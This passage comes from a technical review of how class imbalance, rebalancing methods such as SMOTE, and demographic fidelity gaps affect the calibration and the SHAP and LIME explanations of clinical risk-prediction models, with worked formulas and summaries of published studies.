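Smoking has the longer bar in the first three rows, and age has the longer bar in the last. When the disease is rare, the risk stays close to zero until the patient is both older and a smoker. In the comparison with the person who never smoked, the two inputs therefore share the increase fairly evenly, with 2.6 points for smoking and 1.7 for age. Age also receives all 3.3 points in the comparison with the other smoker. A reader who saw only the two probability charts might conclude that the second model had learned to give smoking less weight.

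### The lung-cancer study

Rai and colleagues tested how explanations change with the share of cases, using British primary-care records of 8,412 patients with lung cancer and about 1.4 million without it. The models had 27 inputs, including age, smoking, symptoms and earlier illnesses. The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and drew eight training sets of 13,460 patients each from the rest.

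| Share with lung cancer | Cases | Non-cases for each case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,730 | 1 |
| 40% | 5,384 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4,038 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2,692 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,346 | 9 |
| 5% | 673 | 19 |
| 1% | 135 | 99 |
| 0.6% (original share) | 82 | 163 |

On each set they trained an XGBoost model, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron, which is a simple neural network. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 100 test patients, and compared each model's ten top-ranked inputs with those of the balanced model of the same type. If $A$ and $B$ are the two lists, the measures of overlap and rank agreement are

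$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\{s \in A \cap B : \mathrm{rank}_A(s) = \mathrm{rank}_B(s)\}|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists share seven inputs and contain 13 different inputs in total, their overlap is 7/13, or 54%. If three of the shared inputs are in the same position in both lists, rank agreement is 3/13, or 23%.

Both measures generally fell as lung cancer became rarer in the training data. They were lowest at the original share, where rank agreement with the balanced model was below 10% for all three types of model, with both SHAP and LIME. The XGBoost model and the neural network also became worse at telling cases from non-cases once the share fell to 5%. The random forest's explanations changed too, even though its AUC stayed high throughout.

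Rai and colleagues also describe one patient with lung cancer. Smoking had a SHAP value of 0.16 and ranked second in the balanced XGBoost model, but had a value of 0.05 and ranked third in the model trained on the original share of cases. LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01, and diabetes without end-stage complications entered the top five.

Partial dependence plots showed how the models' predictions varied with age and smoking. To draw one for age, the software gives every patient the same age, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. The balanced XGBoost model predicted a steadily higher risk with age, as expected from epidemiology, but the curve was erratic when only 0.6% of the training data were cases. With rare cases, the random forest still had a generally rising curve for age and a plausible pattern for smoking. The neural network's curve for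 age was roughly straight in both versions, but the version trained on rare cases predicted the highest risk for heavy ex-smokers instead of current smokers.

Rai and colleagues also compared the explanations for 100 patients with lung cancer and 100 without. Both groups' explanations differed greatly from the balanced model's, but there was no significant difference between the groups in overlap or rank agreement. This result fits a change in the model as a whole, which would affect everyone's explanation. It is weaker evidence that the classes are affected equally, because SHAP rank agreement was below 5% in both, leaving almost no room for it to fall further in one class than in the other.

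### Imbalance or too few cases?

Every training set was the same size, so a lower share of cases also meant fewer cases. The balanced model was trained on 6,730 people with lung cancer and the most imbalanced one on 82. Smoking status had nine categories, so the most imbalanced set had about nine cases per category on average. A developer with access to this database would not face that shortage, because the full training data had the same 0.6% share of cases as the most imbalanced set but contained all 6,730 cases and 1.1 million other patients.

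Rai and colleagues report neither of two models that would have helped to separate the explanations. One trained on the full data would have kept the imbalance without the shortage of cases, and one trained on 82 cases and 82 non-cases would have had few cases but no imbalance.

Their partial dependence plots suggest that the shortage of cases is the explanation. Adding a constant to the log-odds cannot turn a rising curve into a falling one, so if risk rises with age for each patient in the balanced population, it also does so in the original population. The erratic curve must therefore come from a poor estimate of the pattern, as one would expect from a flexible model with 82 cases.

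*SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* varied only the class ratio in gene-expression data, keeping the smaller class at 5 or 10 patients and adding patients to the larger one. Accuracy in the smaller class fell markedly, even though the models had more data in total. The ratio can therefore do harm by itself, but accuracy depends on a probability cut-off. As the larger class grows, the constant $c$ pushes the smaller class's predicted probabilities below 50%, which can happen without any change in how the model ranks its inputs.

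The change of scale accounts for at least part of the fall in the SHAP values, which Rai and colleagues' charts show as probabilities. If the imbalanced model's average prediction was close to 0.6%, an extra 5 percentage points for smoking would raise the risk about ninefold. Adding 16 points to an average of 50% would raise it by about a third. The imbalanced model's shorter bar therefore does not show that it relied less on smoking, and the invented example shows that the change of scale can also alter a feature's rank. In Rai and colleagues' theoretical account of SHAP, the background distribution can change along with the model, which would also alter the scores.

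Rank agreement is also a strict measure. If one input moves from tenth place to first and the other nine keep their order, the overlap is 100% but rank agreement is zero. With 27 inputs, two random top-ten lists would average about 2% rank agreement and 23% overlap. Agreement below 10% is therefore very low, but it does not mean that the models shared almost none of their important inputs. Many of the 27 inputs are uncommon illnesses, so those in the lower places of a patient's top ten probably have small, similar scores and easily change order.

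The balanced model was the reference because many medical studies rebalance their data, but nobody knows whether its explanations were right. It learned from an artificial population and, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, overestimates the probability of lung cancer. Their significance tests add little because the balanced model agrees perfectly with itself by definition, so any model that consistently differs from it will show a significant difference. The study doesn't describe a comparison with a second balanced model, trained with a new random draw of non-cases, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect when the share of cases stays the same.

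Their explanation of LIME's behaviour is also doubtful. They argue that a model trained on rare cases gives most altered copies of a patient an output of 0, so the surrogate describes the majority class. This would be a serious problem if LIME were fitted to yes-or-no predictions, but for classifiers it is normally fitted to probabilities. *Can We Trust Explanation!* (Shah, ten Teije and Volders, 2025) also compared the surrogate's probabilities with the original model's when evaluating LIME on breast-cancer treatment. A copy with a risk of 0.2% and one with a risk of 4% are both negative at a 50% cut-off, but the surrogate can still learn from the difference. LIME's coefficients do shrink with the probabilities, and a straight line may fit poorly where each risk factor multiplies a small risk, but these problems of scale and fit would occur even if the model had learned the same pattern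 from both datasets.

### Why equally good models disagree

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains the model on the same data. For example, one model may rely mainly on systolic blood pressure and another on mean blood pressure, with almost identical predictions. Researchers call the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two equally good models rank a pair of inputs by importance in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. A ranking must change with the model, disagree with some of the models, or leave the two inputs tied. In their tests on a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements with average importances of 0.940 and 0.901 changed order in 48% of cases.

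They give a formula for how often this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average importance of two inputs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one trained model to the next. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the usual order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\Delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the difference is twice the standard deviation, about 2% of models reverse the pair. Applied to models trained on fresh samples of patients, the formula shows what a shortage of cases could do. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so going from 6,730 cases to 82 would make $\sigma$ about nine times larger. About 41% of models would then reverse the same pair. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that a shortage of cases alone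 could reorder many of the inputs in the lung-cancer study.

Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance using artificial data with ten inputs in two groups of five. Inputs within a group had a correlation of 0.8, which gave 20 correlated pairs. They trained 30 models at each imbalance ratio and measured how often two models ranked the inputs in a pair differently.

| Ratio of classes | Unstable pairs | Highest rate of disagreement |
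|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 | 0.480 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 | 0.517 |

The last column barely changes because, even with balanced data, disagreement over the least stable pair of inputs was already near its maximum. With 30 models, disagreement is greatest when 15 rank one input higher and 15 rank the other higher. In that case, 225 of the 435 possible pairs of models disagree, or 0.517. With imbalanced data, the models also disagreed more about pairs of inputs that had been stable.

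Caraker and colleagues attribute the instability to the small class, which constrains the model less and so lets more patterns fit the data almost equally well. Other losses of information had a similar effect. In a related simulation with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20. But when one of two correlated inputs had a clearly larger true effect, their order never changed, so instability is mainly a problem for inputs of similar importance.

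Averaging SHAP values over many models makes the ranking steadier, and Caraker and colleagues report that using 25 or more models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. The average can still be wrong, because models that differ only in their random starting point all learn from the same patients, and averaging does not remove a coincidence those patients share.

Earlier evidence comes from lending. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2023) made British mortgage data from 2016 to 2020 progressively more imbalanced. SHAP and LIME explanations both became less stable, and two public credit datasets gave similar results. The follow-up, *Evaluating the stability of model explanations* (2025), found a larger effect in models that weight each mistake by its financial cost. Credit records differ from medical ones, but these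 findings make it less likely that the lung-cancer result is specific to one database.

### Spurious cues in rare classes

With few cases, a model can also learn a coincidence. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, illustrate this with an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present in half of all patients. The probability that all $n$ patients in the rare class have the same value is

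$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

This probability is 25% for three patients and about 0.2% for ten. Even at 0.2%, a dataset with 20,000 such features would contain about 39 that are identical in all ten patients.

Data from patients without the disease can show that the pattern is a coincidence. If half of them have the same value of the feature as the ten cases, the feature is clearly not a good predictor. Extra majority-class records are therefore useful, and a developer who discards them to balance the classes loses evidence against spurious cues. The extra records help less when the cue is rare outside the disease class. If a hospital's label appears on several images of a rare cancer and on almost no others, it will look like a sign of cancer however many healthy images the developer adds.

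Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of class imbalance on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. They used 100 images from the rare class and arranged the data so that one hospital characteristic appeared in 90% of them but in only 10% of the other images. They then increased the number of images from the common class. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose with a moderate surplus of common images and fell again when there were 30 common images for each rare one.

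Their main results, from data without the hospital cue, also suggest that the number of rare images mattered more than the ratio. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. With ordinary training on 100 rare images, increasing the ratio from 10:1 to 30:1 lowered the score from 86.9% to 85.3%. Doubling the rare images to 200 while keeping the ratio at 10:1 raised it from 86.9% to 92.0%.

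Giving the rare images more weight did not solve the problem, because the same 100 images contain the same coincidences however often the model sees them. Hackstein and Bender instead generated altered images that changed the model's prediction. A teacher, which was another model trained on plentiful data, then judged whether the true diagnosis had also changed. If it had not, the model was relying on something irrelevant, and the corrected image became new training data. With 100 rare images and a ratio of 10:1, this raised the F1 score from 87.8% to 92.0%. A hospital studying a rare disease would not have such a teacher. A pathologist could take its place, but would have to label many artificial images.

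A spurious cue can also come from a rare combination of class and group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes models that learned to use sex to recognise blond hair because the data contained few blond men. This can happen even when neither men nor blond people are rare in the data. An accurate saliency map may reveal such a shortcut, but according to the same paper, attribution methods can miss some kinds, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in an image.

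### What rebalancing costs

If much of the trouble comes from having too few cases, rebalancing can do little about it, because dropping healthy patients discards information and repeating cases adds none. Rebalancing does change the predicted risks, by almost exactly the amount expected from the log-odds argument.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risks. The calibration intercept measures one part of it: the amount that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make the average prediction right. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. A model trained on fully balanced classes should have an intercept of about $-\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$ when a hospital uses it on ordinary patients, where $\pi$ is the outcome's prevalence among those patients.

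van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this for logistic regression in simulations and in women with ovarian tumours. They tried dropping non-cases at random, repeating cases at random, and SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the same three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, including people with suspected coronary artery disease.

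| Data | Share with the outcome | Predicted intercept | Observed intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |

For a woman whose true risk of a malignant ovarian tumour is 10%, the predicted shift would raise the estimated risk to about 32%. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' analysis, using the rebalanced models to select women for treatment at a threshold of 30% or more did more harm than good, based on a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against cancers found.

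Rebalancing brought little benefit. Its main apparent advantage is that a model finds more cases at a cut-off of 50%, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results without rebalancing by lowering the cut-off to 19.2%. Across Andersen and colleagues' datasets, the median AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The exception was a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, whose AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 when they dropped non-cases. But its probabilities became much less accurate, and it did worse on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases.

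In the simulations, correcting the intercept almost always fixed the average prediction. The correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds, so it changes only the base value of a SHAP chart drawn in log-odds. In a chart drawn in probabilities, it changes both the base value and the bars, which usually become shorter when the outcome is rare. Without the correction, a doctor sees bars that add up to an exaggerated risk.

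More flexible models do not always follow the simple formula. For deaths within 48 hours in intensive care, the predicted intercept was −3.03. Andersen and colleagues' gradient-boosted trees had an intercept of −3.16 when trained on fewer survivors, but −0.91 when trained on repeated deaths. This is probably because flexible models can closely fit the repeated patients individually instead of raising everyone's risk by the same amount.

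Subtracting a constant cannot repair a model whose predictions are too extreme. Such a model has a calibration slope below 1, which means that its log-odds vary too much between patients. SMOTE lowered the slope from 0.91 to 0.62 for a neural network that predicted diabetes in a survey of 253,680 US adults. Correcting a slope of 0.62 would shrink the differences in log-odds by more than a third. SHAP values in log-odds add up to those differences, so they are too large to describe the patients' actual risks, even if they describe the network perfectly.

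SMOTE can also alter the pattern itself, because it does more than change the share of cases. It picks a patient $x_i$ from the rare class and one of that patient's nearest neighbours in the same class, $x_j$, and creates a new record at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Basic SMOTE might combine two patients aged 60 and 70 into a plausible patient of 64. If only one of them has chronic lung disease, it may give the new patient a value of 0.4 for the disease. Only synthetic cases have such values, so a flexible model can learn to recognise synthetic cases instead of the illness. Some versions of SMOTE avoid fractions by handling categories separately, but they can still create unlikely combinations.

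In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) review theoretical work showing that SMOTE's synthetic cases do not in general follow the distribution of the real ones. The constant $c$ therefore no longer describes the whole change, and SHAP values in log-odds can shift even with unlimited data. In their benchmark, SMOTE made probabilities less accurate in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and model. None of the 71 empirical studies they audited had measured calibration. They also estimate that 37% of applications apply SMOTE before separating the test data. Synthetic records can then carry information from test patients into the training data, which makes the model look better than it is.

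In *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2024) compared models before and after rebalancing and found significant changes in variable importance and partial dependence plots. They suggest weighing the size of these changes against any gain in performance. If the changes are large and performance does not improve, that is a reason to keep the original data, although it does not show which explanation is closer to the medical truth.

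These problems can be present even when the ranking of inputs is stable. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Model for 30-Day Emergency Department Revisits* used SMOTE on data in which 2.2% of records (798 of 36,230) had the outcome. The top two inputs in the SHAP ranking kept their places across five random seeds, and the rest of the top ten moved little. The XGBoost model still overestimated risk. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.169 (lower is better). Predicting 2.2% for everyone would have scored about 0.022 if the test patients had the same outcome rate.

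## Are explanations less accurate for minority patient groups?

Balancing the outcomes in the training data does not make a minority group any larger, and explanation tools may describe the model less accurately for its patients. Researchers test this by measuring fidelity, or how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, in each group. They have found differences in many datasets, but the largest come from law-school and income data. In the best-known audit that included patients, all but one of the differences between men and women were 3 percentage points or less. That audit did not compare patients by ethnicity.

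### How to measure a fidelity gap

A surrogate $g$, such as LIME's linear model, imitates a complex model $f$. Its fidelity over $N$ patients is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\bigl(f(x_i), g(x_i)\bigr)$$

In the simplest version, $L$ is 1 if the two models give the same yes-or-no answer and 0 if they don't, so $F$ is the share of patients on whom they agree. The formula doesn't include the true diagnosis, so a surrogate that matches all of a bad model's answers, including its mistakes, has a fidelity of 100%.

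Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, introduced two measures of the fidelity gap. If $F_k$ is the fidelity in group $k$ and there are $G$ groups, they are

$$\Delta^{\max} = \max_k\,(F - F_k), \qquad \Delta^{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<l} |F_k - F_l|$$

The first measure is how far the worst-served group falls below the average for all patients. The second is the average difference between two groups. An invented example shows why the overall average is not enough.

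| | Patients | Surrogate agrees with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Majority group | 900 | 870 | 96.7% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A developer who reports only the 95% overall agreement hides that the explanation contradicts the model's answer for one in five minority patients. The minority group is a tenth of the patients but has 20 of the 50 disagreements. The maximum gap, between the minority group and all patients, is 15 points. The mean gap, between the minority and majority groups, is 16.7 points.

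The maximum gap depends on group size as well as on fidelity. With two groups, if the worse-served one makes up a share $s$ of the patients, then

$$\Delta^{\max} = (1-s)\,\Delta^{\text{mean}}$$

If fidelity in the example were 16.7 points lower for the majority group instead, the maximum gap would be only 1.7 points. Readers can also use the formula to calculate the size of the worse-served group from two published gaps.

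Agreement between a surrogate and the complex model is a weak test when the outcome is rare. If the model predicts death for 4% of patients, a surrogate that predicts survival for everyone agrees with it 96% of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity with the AUC, using the complex model's yes-or-no predictions in place of the true outcomes. That surrogate would score 0.5, no better than chance.

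### The 2022 audit

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, leaving out sex or race. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates, which imitate a model over the whole dataset. One was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and the other was a small decision tree. The table gives LIME's gaps for the neural networks, in percentage points.

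| Prediction | People | Groups | Maximum gap, agreement | Mean gap, agreement | Mean gap, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | 5 racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Death in intensive care (MIMIC) | 21,139 | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

LIME's gaps were mostly smaller for the logistic regressions, probably because a linear surrogate suits a linear model.

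The best-known figure, 21%, comes from law-school data, and the corresponding figure for intensive care is 0.8 points, so the medical implications are easy to misstate. *In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022), an MIT News article, lists deaths in intensive care among the predictions studied and then gives the 21% without naming its dataset.

The law-school figure also depends on how the researchers trained the network. Because 95% of students passed the bar exam, they repeated the records of students who failed until the two outcomes were equally common. When they trained the network without this step, LIME's mean gap in agreement fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points. The smaller gap does not mean the explanations had become fair, because highly tuned models trained on the original data predicted failure for fewer than 1% of students, and a surrogate could agree with them almost all the time by predicting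 that everyone would pass. Without the repeated records, the decision tree's mean gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 21.7 points.

### What the audit found for patients

The MIMIC results compare men with women. These are the mean gaps in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five repetitions for the AUC.

| Explanation | Model explained | Mean gap, AUC | Mean gap, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
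| LIME | Logistic regression | 3.0 ± 1.8 | 1.1 |
| LIME | Neural network | 1.7 ± 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Additive model | Logistic regression | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Additive model | Neural network | 1.8 ± 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Decision tree | Neural network | 3.0 ± 1.5 | 2.0 |

The decision tree's 8.1-point gap between the sexes is more than twice the 3.6-point gap in the logistic regression's own AUC. But the 8.1-point estimate is based on few patients. The test set held about 2,100 people, a tenth of the data, and the logistic regression predicted death for about 4% of them, or roughly 85 men and women combined. A standard approximation for the AUC gives the 8.1-point gap a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could account for all of it.

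The logistic regression's AUC was identical in all five repetitions, which suggests that they used the same test patients. If so, the standard deviation of 0.8 shows how much the gap varies between refits of the tree, not how much it would change with new patients. The significance tests are also weak evidence, because both gap measures are zero or positive by definition and chance differences make them positive in almost any sample. In the test that Balagopalan and colleagues used, five positive values out of five are enough for a p-value of 0.03.

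In MIMIC, both global surrogates explained both models less accurately for women than for men. But the ratios of the published gaps imply that women were nearly half of the test patients, so the audit provides little evidence about groups that make up 3% or 4% of a hospital's records.

### Was the minority always worse off?

Balagopalan and colleagues list the group with the least accurate explanations in each of 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate. It was the largest group in seven combinations, the smallest in six and one in between in three. All three in-between cases come from the law-school data, which have five groups. In the datasets with two groups, the majority and the minority were each worse off six times.

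LIME's largest difference between two groups also disadvantaged the majority. For the network that predicted income, fidelity in the worse-served group was 6.9 points below the overall average (the maximum gap) and 20.6 points below the other group (the mean gap). The worse-served group therefore made up $1 - 6.9/20.6$, or about two thirds, of the people tested, which in those data means men. Popoola and Sheppard repeat a claim that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, but this audit does not show that pattern. A hospital would have to measure fidelity in every group, since it can't assume that the smallest one has the worst explanations.

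### Why SHAP had no gap

SHAP's fidelity gap was zero in every dataset because its scores always add up to the model's prediction for every patient in every group, a property called local accuracy. The zero gap does not show whether SHAP's explanations are fair, because it does not test how SHAP divided the prediction among the inputs.

When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP too, and LIME's grew. To see how this can happen, suppose the base value is 10%, the threshold for high risk is 50%, and a chart shows only the two largest scores. One patient has a risk of 60% because lactate adds 35 points and age adds 15, so the two bars account for the whole prediction. Another patient also has a risk of 60%, but because ten inputs add 5 points each. The two bars now bring the total to only 20%, which is below the threshold and contradicts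 the model's high-risk prediction. If patients in one group more often resemble the second patient, shortening the charts creates a fidelity gap even though the full explanations add up correctly for everyone. Clinical software that displays a short list of top factors could have this problem.

### Misjudging whether a model is fair

Auditors sometimes use a surrogate to check whether a complex model treats groups differently. One common criterion is demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Let $D_f$ be the difference between two groups in the share that the complex model flags, and $D_g$ the same difference for the surrogate. For each patient, write the surrogate's output as the model's output plus an error, $g(x_i) = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

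$$D_g - D_f = \bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_0$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_1$ and $\bar\varepsilon_0$ are the average errors in the two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues state this as a theorem. A surrogate shows the model's true disparity only if its average error is the same in both groups.

Unlike the measure of agreement, this formula uses signed errors. Suppose that a model flags 14% of women and 10% of men. Out of every 100 women, a surrogate fails to flag 2 whom the model flags, and out of every 100 men, it flags 2 whom the model does not. The surrogate therefore flags 12% of each sex and appears fair. It also agrees with the model for 98% of women and 98% of men, so the fidelity gap in agreement is zero. An auditor would need the average signed error to discover the model's 4-point disparity.

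In MIMIC, LIME's average error differed between the sexes by 2.0 points for the logistic regression and 1.7 for the neural network. The models' own disparities in demographic parity were 1.4 and 2.0 points. An auditor using LIME to check demographic parity would therefore face an error about as large as the disparity they were looking for. Demographic parity is also a doubtful goal for a clinical model when one group actually has a higher risk.

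### A simulation of decisions

To estimate how fidelity gaps might affect people, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to help decide which law-school applicants to admit. The officer's chance of a correct decision depended on whether the model was right and whether the explanation was good.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
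| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

Researchers kept the average fidelity of explanations at 85% while widening the fidelity gap between men and women. Decisions became less accurate for the sex with worse explanations, and the researchers estimate that more than 200 of about 60,000 applicants a year could receive a wrong decision as a result.

The effect per person is small. If the model is right for 95% of applicants, a poor explanation lowers the chance of a correct decision by $0.95 \times 2.8 - 0.05 \times 3.0$, or about 2.5 percentage points. Even if explanations had 100% fidelity for one sex and 70% for the other, decision accuracy would differ between the sexes by less than 1 percentage point.

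The result also follows directly from the numbers in the table. The two numbers for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, and Balagopalan and colleagues chose the two for poor explanations because they seemed reasonable. Under these assumptions, a poor explanation helps whenever the model is wrong, because it makes the user more suspicious, so worse explanations would improve decisions for patients whose deaths the model fails to predict. The simulation shows how a fidelity gap could lead to unequal decisions, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital.

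### Measures other than fidelity

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) begins with a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant inputs such as the hospital's name. The explanations reveal this for male patients, so doctors ignore the model. For female patients, the explanations wrongly give fever and heart rate as the reasons, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. The experiments used records about credit, school performance and reoffending, not medical data, and compared the sexes in the first two and racial groups in the third.

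They tested six attribution methods on logistic regressions and neural networks, with five measures of quality.

| Measure | What it records | Combinations with a significant group difference |
|---|---|---|
| Match with known weights | Share of the top five features that are also among a logistic regression's five largest weights | 2 of 18 |
| Prediction gap | Change in the prediction after small random changes to every feature outside the top five | 11 of 36 |
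| Stability | Change in the scores after small random changes to all of a person's features | 5 of 36 |
| Consistency | Change in the scores when the method runs again on the same person | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with a score above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

"Consistency" here means that repeated runs on one model agree, which is a narrower test than retraining the model. Of the 162 combinations, 30 (18.5%) had a significant difference, compared with about eight expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Seven of the 11 significant differences in the prediction gap were in neural networks.

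Dai and colleagues found a significant difference in 8 of 27 combinations for SHAP and 3 of 27 for LIME. The other audit found no gap for SHAP, but the two results are compatible because that audit examined whether the scores added up to the prediction, while Dai and colleagues examined which features ranked highest.

However, some of these differences may arise even when the explanations are correct. In a linear model, someone with an average value on the most heavily weighted feature correctly receives a SHAP value of zero for it, which lowers the match with the known weights. If one group is closer to the average on that feature, the groups will differ even though every SHAP value is exact. The results on the credit data fit this account. The match differed between the sexes for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply a weight by the person's distance from a reference, but not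 for two methods based on gradients alone, which return the weights themselves.

The prediction gap has a similar problem. It is

$$E\bigl[\,|h(x) - h(\tilde x)|\,\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the predicted probability and $\tilde x$ is the person's record after the random changes. Probabilities move most when they are near 50%, so a group with more borderline predictions can have a larger gap even if the explanations pick out the right features equally often. Dai and colleagues themselves say that a difference in sparsity is not necessarily a problem, since the model may really use more features for one group.

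Later work outside medicine found differences more often. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) compared six attribution methods and found significant and sizeable gender differences in 49% to 60% of combinations, depending on the method. The rates for SHAP (59%) and LIME (57%) were near the top of that range.

### What causes the gaps?

If small numbers were the main cause, giving a group more training data should close the gap. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, using simulated data so they could change one thing at a time. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained logistic regressions and neural networks with and without the group as an input, and measured LIME's mean gap in agreement.

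They first increased one group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%. In models without the group as an input, the gap barely changed. It was 0.19 points at both shares for the neural network and fell from 0.23 to 0.21 for the logistic regression. In models that used the group as an input, the gaps were larger but still no more than 1.6 points.

Next, they removed part of one group's range from the training data, as could happen if a hospital saw only seriously ill patients from that group. They also tested concept shift, in which the same inputs relate to the outcome differently in different groups. A medical example is the low neutrophil counts of people with the Duffy-null phenotype.

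In the simulation of concept shift, a person's risk was 90% if

$$0.5\,C + b\,L - 0.2 \ge 0$$

and 10% otherwise, where $C$ and $L$ are two inputs. In one group, $b$ was always 0.5. In the other it was 0.5 for "low" shift, which means no difference at all, −0.5 for "moderate" and −1.5 for "high". With moderate or high shift, a larger $L$ pushed people in one group towards high risk and people in the other away from it. The table shows the mean gaps in percentage points.

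| Condition | Network without group | Network with group | Logistic regression without group | Logistic regression with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data cover 20% of one group's range | 0.84 | 4.46 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Moderate concept shift | 3.70 | 1.47 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High concept shift | 27.63 | 5.92 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

The 27.6-point gap occurred in the neural network that did not have the group as an input. Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that leaving the group out can hide its importance to the predictions. This is plausible because, in the simulation, $L$ was on average 0.7 higher in one group than in the other among people with the same $C$. A flexible network could therefore largely infer the group from these two inputs and learn a different pattern for each group. LIME then approximated those patterns with a single linear model that had no coefficient for the group.

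The logistic regression without the group had a fidelity gap of only 0.04 points under the same conditions, meaning that LIME described it almost equally well for everyone. However, the model could not represent two opposite patterns, and the difference in its accuracy between the groups grew as the shift increased. A hospital that checked only the fidelity gap would prefer this model, even though the pattern LIME accurately described was wrong for some patients.

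Balagopalan and colleagues also found signs that group information affects these gaps. In all four datasets, they could predict a person's group from the other inputs better than chance. When they rebuilt the MIMIC models from ten inputs that revealed almost nothing about sex, the gaps in agreement for global surrogates fell to 0.6 points or less. The decision trees still had AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points, but these models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes the AUC unreliable.

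Repeating minority records until the groups were equal in size had mixed effects. For the law-school network, LIME's maximum gap fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points, while the decision tree's rose from 11.5 to 17.4. In MIMIC, the tree's AUC gap for the logistic regression fell from 8.1 to 5.8, a change well within the margin of error. Retraining the surrogates themselves narrowed some gaps but did not remove them.

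Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than another when the groups are the same size but differ in their feature values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations. The smaller models tended to replace the actual scores with something plausible. On credit data, one of them ranked checking account status first regardless of its SHAP value. Particular feature values triggered such errors, so groups in which those values were more common received more wrong explanations. The study found 19 group differences in faithfulness, none of them in the two most faithful models.

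### Do small numbers matter, then?

These results contradict the claim that a group's small size alone makes its explanations less faithful. In the simulation, a group with 5% of the training data had almost no gap in faithfulness when it followed the same pattern as everyone else, because the model could learn that pattern from the majority. The gap was very large when two groups were the same size but had opposite patterns.

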